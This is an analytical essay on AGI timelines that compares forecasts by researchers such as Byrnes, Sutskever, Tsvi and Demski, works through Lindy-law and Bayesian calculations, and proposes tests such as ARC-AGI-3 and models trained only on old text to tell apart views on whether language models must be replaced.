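Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years, given in *Foom & Doom 1* in June 2025, means 2030 to 2050. He wouldn't rule out 2030, because language models went from nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. In that time companies had to build huge data centres and train a large workforce, and a new method could use both from the start. He wouldn't rule out 2050 either, because simple ideas can go undiscovered for a long time. Wheeled suitcases, for example, could have appeared many years earlier.

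Byrnes gave the same range in June 2026, adding that the real figure might be lower or higher. A year of rapid progress in language models had not shortened his estimate, which is consistent with his view that the models will help with the discovery only as ordinary software does.

Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that AI that could learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected an age of research to follow. He thought making models 100 times larger would improve them but not transform what they can do, because they generalise much worse than people. He would not describe his company's ideas for fixing this, so outsiders can't judge how close it is to a solution.

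Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that agents able to do an employee's work were about a decade away. He named several missing abilities, including continual learning and reliable computer use, and thought these problems were solvable but hard. He was mainly estimating how long it will take to improve language models, so his forecast is little help in predicting how long it would take to replace them.

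Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has estimated that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at least ten years away. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but won't be a language model. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis predicts that no known method will reach AGI, but doesn't estimate when an unknown method might.

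Tsvi gives the most sceptical figure, a 0.5–1% chance of AGI by 2030, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. He argues that general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas that evolution found through an enormous search and that people mostly haven't discovered. Models can't easily learn these ideas from human text, he argues, because writers leave out the failed attempts and small mental steps that led to a discovery. Because so little is known about what is missing, he thinks forecasters should spread their probability of AGI arriving over a long period.

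Tsvi compares extrapolating from language models to watching carriages go from one horse to eight and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because people invented other technologies.

Demski put the chance of superintelligence by 2030 at 50–60% at the start of the debate and at about 30% by the end. Demski expected the largest training runs to grow 568-fold over the five years to 2030, but gave superintelligence at most a 10% chance if nothing else changed. The rest of the 30% depended on new training techniques and on AI that helps researchers.

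### What changed in 2026

The biggest revisions of 2026 concern whether language models will fall short, rather than how long a replacement would take. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that many experts doubted short timelines during 2025 and then, early in 2026, suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. In November, Patel moved to earlier dates.

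In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to slightly below 30%. He also expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person years, if the results were easy to check and the tasks needed few new ideas.

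Cole Wyeth, one of the sceptics in the discussion under Tsvi's debate, argued in 2025 that language models were very bad at acting on their own, and pointed out that Claude could not run a vending-machine business. He said he would change his mind if AI could do realistic software tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours. Greenblatt forecasts that AI will do far longer tasks than that, although Wyeth's "realistic" tasks may be messier than the ones Greenblatt had in mind.

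### What the surveys asked

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the best-known survey on whether current methods suffice. Of its 475 respondents, about two thirds of whom were academics, 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

A respondent who expected language models with continual learning to succeed could still have answered "unlikely", because scaling alone would not add continual learning. The result therefore doesn't show that three quarters of experts think language models are a dead end, though people often cite it as proof that they do. The respondents also answered before most of the progress that companies have made with RL. For both reasons, a forecaster shouldn't treat 76% as the probability that language models must be replaced.

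Surveys that ask for dates usually don't separate the case where current methods work from the case where they don't. Their results are also unstable. The median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median a year before. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording such a question, without changing the definition, can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

### Improving language models or replacing them

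Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026, describes four separate routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling, a change of paradigm, large groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves AI. Genewein and colleagues expect work on all four to go on at once, with progress on one helping the others. If scaling reached a limit, researchers would probably work harder on new paradigms.

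Genewein and colleagues also distinguish a paradigm shift from an "evolution" of present methods. They describe a fairly broad consensus that today's recipe of pretraining, further training and longer thinking won't reach human-level AGI by itself. Large teams are already working on much of what is missing, including continual learning, much longer memory and practice in interactive environments, and Genewein and colleagues count these as evolutions. A shift would be something like a completely new architecture, chips that imitate the brain's spiking neurons, or a first stage of training that uses RL instead of text prediction. Silver's plan to train without human data would therefore count as a shift.

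The distinction greatly affects forecast dates. Two people may both say that current methods are not enough, while one expects an upgrade in two years and the other expects a discovery in twenty. A forecaster should ask what each person expects before using their view.

Genewein and colleagues give no date for a paradigm shift and say that predicting one is nearly impossible. Of their four routes, only scaling has a track record that forecasters can fit a model to. Forecasters have to use weaker methods to estimate the chance of a paradigm shift, because leaving it out of a forecast amounts to giving it zero probability.

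### Counting past breakthroughs

Astral Codex Ten uses Lindy's law to estimate the wait for the next major advance. This rule of thumb holds that something that has lasted a given time will probably last about that long again. The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before the essay, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years. The essay dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a median wait of 16 years for an advance of that size.

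These figures follow from assuming that today is equally likely to fall anywhere between the last advance and the next. If the last one came a years ago, then

P(next advance within t years) = t ÷ (a + t)

For the transformer, this gives a 25% chance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. The essay concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should treat its arrival in the late 2020s or early 2030s as a serious possibility.

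The answer depends heavily on which past advance resembles the missing one. The table applies the formula to dates from the essay.

| Last advance of the required size | Years before 2026 | Chance of another by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning (2024) | 2 | 67% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 31% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 20% |
| Multi-layer neural network (1967) | 59 | 6% |

The formula also assumes that a single advance will be enough. Demski counted two major changes in how companies train language models: the feedback training behind ChatGPT in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. That is about one every two years. If such changes arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within five years is 92%, of at least three 46%, and of at least five 11%. A forecaster who accepts Demski's rate but thinks five ideas are missing should expect a long wait. Tsvi would add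 that the missing ideas are much deeper than the two Demski counted.

### Researchers, chips and help from AI

Counting only years leaves out how many people are doing the research. If the number of AI researchers doubles every three years, the field will do as much work in the next 2.7 years as it did in the last nine. Astral Codex Ten argues that growth in a field usually just makes up for ideas getting harder to find, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. But AI research has grown unusually fast, so the essay treats the Lindy estimates as upper bounds.

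But most of the new researchers work on language models. If those models lack something fundamental, as Tsvi believes, tripling the speed of work on them won't bring AGI much closer. Astral Codex Ten itself expects leading companies to avoid risky alternatives as long as scaling keeps working, so the number of people looking for a replacement may not grow quickly until language models stall.

Existing chips shorten the time between finding a method and using it. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and Astral Codex Ten attributes most of that delay to building up computing power, which companies now have. Cheaper computing also lets laboratories run more experiments in search of a method. A commenter on Byrnes's post estimated in 2025 that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost $200,000, and would cost about $30,000 five years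 later. A laboratory with $6 million could then do 200 such training runs instead of 30. The commenter gave about a 20% chance of AGI within ten years if current progress stalled.

Cheaper experiments help only if researchers have some idea of what to try. Money could also become scarcer. Demski thinks investment in computing can't keep growing at its recent rate beyond about 2028 to 2030, and that the yearly chance of superintelligence will drop sharply if it hasn't arrived by then. Tsvi asked why the chance should drop so sharply when the field might need only a little more algorithmic work. Demski replied that companies would have less money and talent to do that work, and that failure despite so much investment would be evidence against the method. These are good reasons to expect slower progress in large-scale AI after a disappointment, but they apply less to Byrnes's method, which he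 expects to need very few chips.

Help from current AI could change these dates more than anything else. Demski argues that AI research has long had too few people to carry out its ideas. A professor's plan might take several generations of graduate students 30 years to build. If AI could do the programming in a few weeks, researchers could test a huge backlog of untried ideas and combine the ones that worked, even if the AI had no original ideas.

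Tsvi accepts that AI could speed up the search somewhat but doubts that it would more than double the pace. Most researchers never have the kind of idea he thinks is needed, and those who do have usually struggled with a problem for years, so ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many such ideas.

*Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) makes the opposite case. AI that thought no better than a person but worked 100 times faster could do theoretical research 100 times faster, as long as the work didn't have to wait for slow experiments. It might then find ways to make AI smarter as well as faster.

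Recent results in mathematics support Demski's side of this argument. Claude did more than carry out a professor's plan when it found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm. But Tsvi specifically predicted that language models would not soon invent many concepts that mathematicians find interesting, and AI's best-known results so far answer questions people had already asked. Still, inventing a new learning algorithm might be more like finding a better method for 3-SAT than creating a new branch of mathematics, especially if researchers can test the algorithm quickly.

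### Averaging the two cases

Suppose the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2030 is 80% if current methods suffice (counting upgrades such as continual learning as current methods) and 15% if they don't. The 15% is roughly half the Lindy estimate for a transformer-sized advance, on the assumption that half of such advances would lead to TED-AI in time.

A forecaster who is 60% confident that current methods suffice gets

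0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 15% = 54%

and one who is 30% confident gets

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 15% = 34.5%

The two forecasters are 30 percentage points apart on whether current methods suffice, but only 19.5 points apart on the date.

Now suppose that if current methods don't suffice, the AI they produce has some chance of finding the missing method early enough to restore the 80% chance. The forecaster must then limit the 15% to cases in which people find the method without that help, to avoid counting the same discoveries twice.

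| Chance that current AI finds the method early | TED-AI by 2030 if current methods don't suffice | Forecast at 60% confidence | Forecast at 30% confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 54% | 34.5% | 19.5 points |
| 20% | 28% | 59.2% | 43.6% | 15.6 points |
| 40% | 41% | 64.4% | 52.7% | 11.7 points |
| 60% | 54% | 69.6% | 61.8% | 7.8 points |

The better current AI is at finding a replacement for language models, the less the forecast depends on whether they must be replaced. But the 80% chance after a discovery may be too high for this route, since making the discovery would use up some of the time before 2030. If that chance were 50%, the forecasts in the 40% row would be 59.6% and 44.3%, a gap of 15.3 points.

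The gap shrinks only if both forecasters expect the same amount of help from AI, and they often don't. Byrnes, for example, doubts both that language models will suffice and that they will find the new method. Differences like this can widen the gap. A forecaster who is 30% confident that language models will suffice and expects no help from AI ends up at 34.5%. One who is 60% confident and also gives AI a 60% chance of finding the method ends up at 69.6%, about 35 points higher.

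The gap also depends on the year chosen. Suppose that by 2040 the chance of TED-AI is 95% if current methods suffice and 60% if they don't. The original gap of 19.5 points then falls to 10.5, even with no help from AI, because people would have had ten more years to find a replacement.

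## Observations that would tell the views apart

Two forecasters who disagree about whether current methods suffice can agree in advance on which results would change their minds. A result supports a view only if that view made it more likely than the alternatives did. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to views A and B. On view A, AI has a 60% chance of passing some test next year, and on view B it has a 15% chance. If AI passes, confidence in A becomes

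P(A | pass) = (0.5 × 60%) ÷ (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 15%) = 80%

The pass was four times as likely on view A as on view B, and only this ratio matters to the update, so probabilities of 4% and 1% would have had the same effect. If AI had failed, the forecaster's confidence in A would have dropped to 32%, because failure was about half as likely on A as on B. If a pass had been 90% likely on both views, it would have left the forecaster at 50%, however impressive it was.

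### Learning an unfamiliar game

Patel thinks one of the main ways people still differ from AI is that they can quickly master unfamiliar video games. The best-known test of this is ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March. An agent sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. It isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to work out both by playing. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, so having read a lot helps little directly.

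The benchmark scores each level by dividing the number of actions a first-time human player needs by the number the AI takes, then squaring the result. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human therefore gets a quarter of the credit. The Decoder warns that the 100% often quoted for people is not on the same scale. That figure means that people could solve every game, not that they all played efficiently.

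In spring, frontier models could barely play the games in ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. The models often understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it writes, and 99.9% in a set-up that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in the other, and that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard set-up with 81.2%.

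Astra also needed less practice than people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it used fewer actions than the median person who completed each level on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient. Patel's claim no longer holds for small puzzle games, and the result is good evidence against the idea that language models always need far more experience than people.

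Astra could think for a long time before each move, so it may have used far more computation than a person would. That matters little in fields such as drug development, where each attempt costs much more than the thinking before it.

However, the games are short. Human testers attempted about nine in 90 minutes, so each game measures roughly ten minutes of human learning. ARC Prize accepts that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Byrnes's examples of what language models can't do, such as founding and building up a company, take years. Astra's score is somewhat surprising if he is right, but many more scores like it could still be compatible with his view.

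### Physics from old books

Patel's other test, working out general relativity from text written before 1700, is much harder. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a cutoff of 1911, four years before Einstein finished the theory (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

A 1911 cutoff makes a better test than a 1700 cutoff. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and mathematicians had described curved spaces. A model with the 1700 cutoff would have none of this, so every view implies that it would fail.

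Levine and colleagues built Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, from 260 billion tokens of English text written before 1931. To see how far it could go beyond its training data, they showed it some Python programs and asked it to write new ones. With 100 tries at each problem, it solved a few, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, it changed a plus sign to a minus to turn a program that encodes a cipher into one that decodes it. Performance improved slowly with model size.

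Talkie's cutoff is too late for general relativity, though researchers could test it on later ideas, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Its size is a bigger problem. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²² FLOP

The largest training runs of 2026 use around 50,000 times as much compute. All four views predict that a model this small would fail to make a major discovery, so a forecaster would learn almost nothing from its failure. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose cutoff suits Hassabis's question, but it is even smaller, with 7.24 billion parameters and 54 billion tokens of text.

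Researchers can't easily build a much larger model from historical text. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens of it, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A fair test of today's methods at full scale may therefore be impossible unless someone finds a way for models to learn from less text, which is one of the abilities in dispute.

Success would also be hard to trust. Talkie has a little knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations because its filters missed some later text. A few modern footnotes about relativity could get through in the same way and spoil the test. Levine and colleagues also used modern Claude models to grade Talkie's answers during RL, and a grader trained on text about relativity might steer a model towards it. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) notes that telling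 a modern model to ignore knowledge from after a given date doesn't work reliably.

Researchers can avoid the shortage of old text by testing models on invented physics. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, proposes a four-stage test in which a model has to infer the laws of an unfamiliar world, formulate them, make predictions and review its reasoning. This works with even the largest models because the answers can't be in their training data. But the models can still use modern mathematics, so a good result would be stronger evidence that they can find laws than that they can invent the concepts needed to state them. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version of its benchmark in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas, which may be a better test of that second ability.

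### Seven tests and their latest readings

Silver's attempt to build AI without human data would be the most direct test of the experience view, but it has no public results yet. Kahn reported in September that three of the six "cofounders" hired by Ineffable had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. AlphaStar began by copying human games, so the team's best-known success in a complicated game did not come from experience alone. If Ineffable fails, that will count against Silver's plan but hardly at all against companies that apply RL to language models.

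Much of the evidence about work without verifiable rewards is anecdotal. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve prize problems in mathematics but can't be his video editor, though he also thinks it does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did. A better test would have clients choose between AI and professional edits without knowing which was which.

Nobody has published a test that follows an agent through one job for months. If a customer's AI improves over six months, the cause may be model upgrades rather than experience. A fair test would therefore compare two copies of the same model, one with six months of experience and one without.

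Few supporters of the four views have made predictions about these tests, so most of the predictions in the table are inferred from their arguments.

| Test | What each view predicts | Latest reading | A clear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning an unfamiliar video game | **Human-data cap:** about as fast as people.<br>**Experience:** faster, after practice on many games.<br>**New method:** much slower in long games.<br>**AI research first:** slow until automated researchers improve learning. | GPT-6 Astra beat the median player's efficiency on 96% of levels, in short games | AI finishes 20 long, newly released games without guides, as fast as first-time players. This would count against the new-method view. |
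| Later physics from old text | **Human-data cap:** fails at any affordable size.<br>**Experience:** fails unless it can run experiments.<br>**New method:** fails.<br>**AI research first:** no firm prediction. | Models too small for a fair test | A model with a 1911 cutoff and no leaks derives general relativity. This would count against the first three views. |
| Agents trained without human data | **Human-data cap:** slow and expensive outside games.<br>**Experience:** superhuman in several fields.<br>**New method:** poor, then suddenly superhuman once someone finds the algorithm.<br>**AI research first:** behind systems that also use human data. | No public results from Ineffable | One agent beats the best language models in three unrelated fields. A slow rise would favour experience, and a sudden one the new method. |
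| Work without verifiable rewards | **Human-data cap:** levels off near professional standard.<br>**Experience:** lags until developers find good rewards.<br>**New method:** stays poor where people learn on the job.<br>**AI research first:** rises soon after AI research is automated. | Level with professional forecasters, but not good enough to replace Patel's editor | Clients in several occupations prefer AI's work to that of top professionals in blind comparisons. This would count against the cap. |
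| Ten times more RL compute | **Human-data cap:** more reliable, few new abilities.<br>**Experience:** new abilities wherever rewards are good.<br>**New method:** gains mainly on tasks like those in training.<br>**AI research first:** enough gain to automate research. | One public run kept improving steadily and another levelled off | With the same pretrained model, gains either spread to very different tasks or stop at the tasks in training. |
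| Months in one job | **Human-data cap:** stops near the level of a good employee.<br>**Experience:** continues past it if feedback is good.<br>**New method:** little lasting gain.<br>**AI research first:** little gain until automated researchers solve the problem. | No public test | After six months, the experienced copy's lead over a fresh copy is large and still growing. This would count against the new-method view. |
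| Speed of AI research | **Human-data cap:** the speedup fades as good data runs short.<br>**Experience:** it lasts where results are easy to score.<br>**New method:** it improves language models without removing their main weakness.<br>**AI research first:** it keeps growing. | Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as before | One year brings as much general progress as the six from GPT-3 to GPT-6. This would favour the AI-research-first view. |

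Some of these results would have a common cause. An AI that learned long games quickly would probably also learn more on the job, so a forecaster who updated fully on both would count much of the same evidence twice.

### Erdil's predictions for 2027

Two more tests have a deadline. In the November debate that Patel hosted, Erdil predicted that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the main online store for computer games. He also expects it to control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation was still 2040, so success on these tests would not refute his slower forecast.

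Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, should be even more confident than Erdil that both predictions will come true. Suppose he gives the Steam prediction a 90% chance and Erdil gives it 70%. Success would then be only 1.3 times as likely on Kokotajlo's view as on Erdil's, while failure would be three times as likely on Erdil's view as on Kokotajlo's. But failure would surprise them both, and might be evidence for even slower progress than Erdil expects.

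How the AI learned would be more informative than whether it succeeded. Many Steam games take dozens of hours to finish, and players have written guides to the popular ones. An AI could follow a guide, which would be imitation, or practise for thousands of hours, which would fit the experience view. If it finished a new game without a guide in about the time a person needs, the claim that language models lack an efficient way to learn would be much harder to defend.

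A robot can learn to fold shirts by copying people who steer its arms, or by trial and error. Folding at human speed would be impressive either way, but a forecaster would learn more from how many demonstrations the robot needed and how it handled a garment it had never seen.

### Results that several views now predict

Benchmark scores often depend on how the test is set up as well as on the model. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the low score to the set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning between moves. The score was therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that language models can't learn as people do.

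*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened in the game, and use it to plan. The software raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model's weights. The low score therefore understated what the model could learn, but the high score is also hard to interpret because engineers had supplied a good method for investigating unfamiliar games.

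Revenue is even less informative. A company could earn a great deal from AI that only matched ordinary professionals, which the human-data cap allows, or little from an excellent automated researcher that it kept for its own use. Patel points out that well-defined programming is a small part of the IT industry, which he puts at 1% of the economy. Fast-growing sales of coding tools therefore do not necessarily mean that AI is getting better at other jobs. A more useful observation would be whether customers supervise the same AI less after it has worked for them for several months.

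Superhuman results in one checkable field are less informative than they used to be. AI's proofs of famous conjectures were strong evidence against a hard cap, but the remaining views are all compatible with more such proofs. If each view implies at least a 90% chance of another in 2027, seeing one could raise a forecaster's confidence in one view over another from 50% to at most 53%. Forecasters would learn more if AI posed a question that mathematicians chose to build a new field around, but mathematicians might need years to recognise its value.
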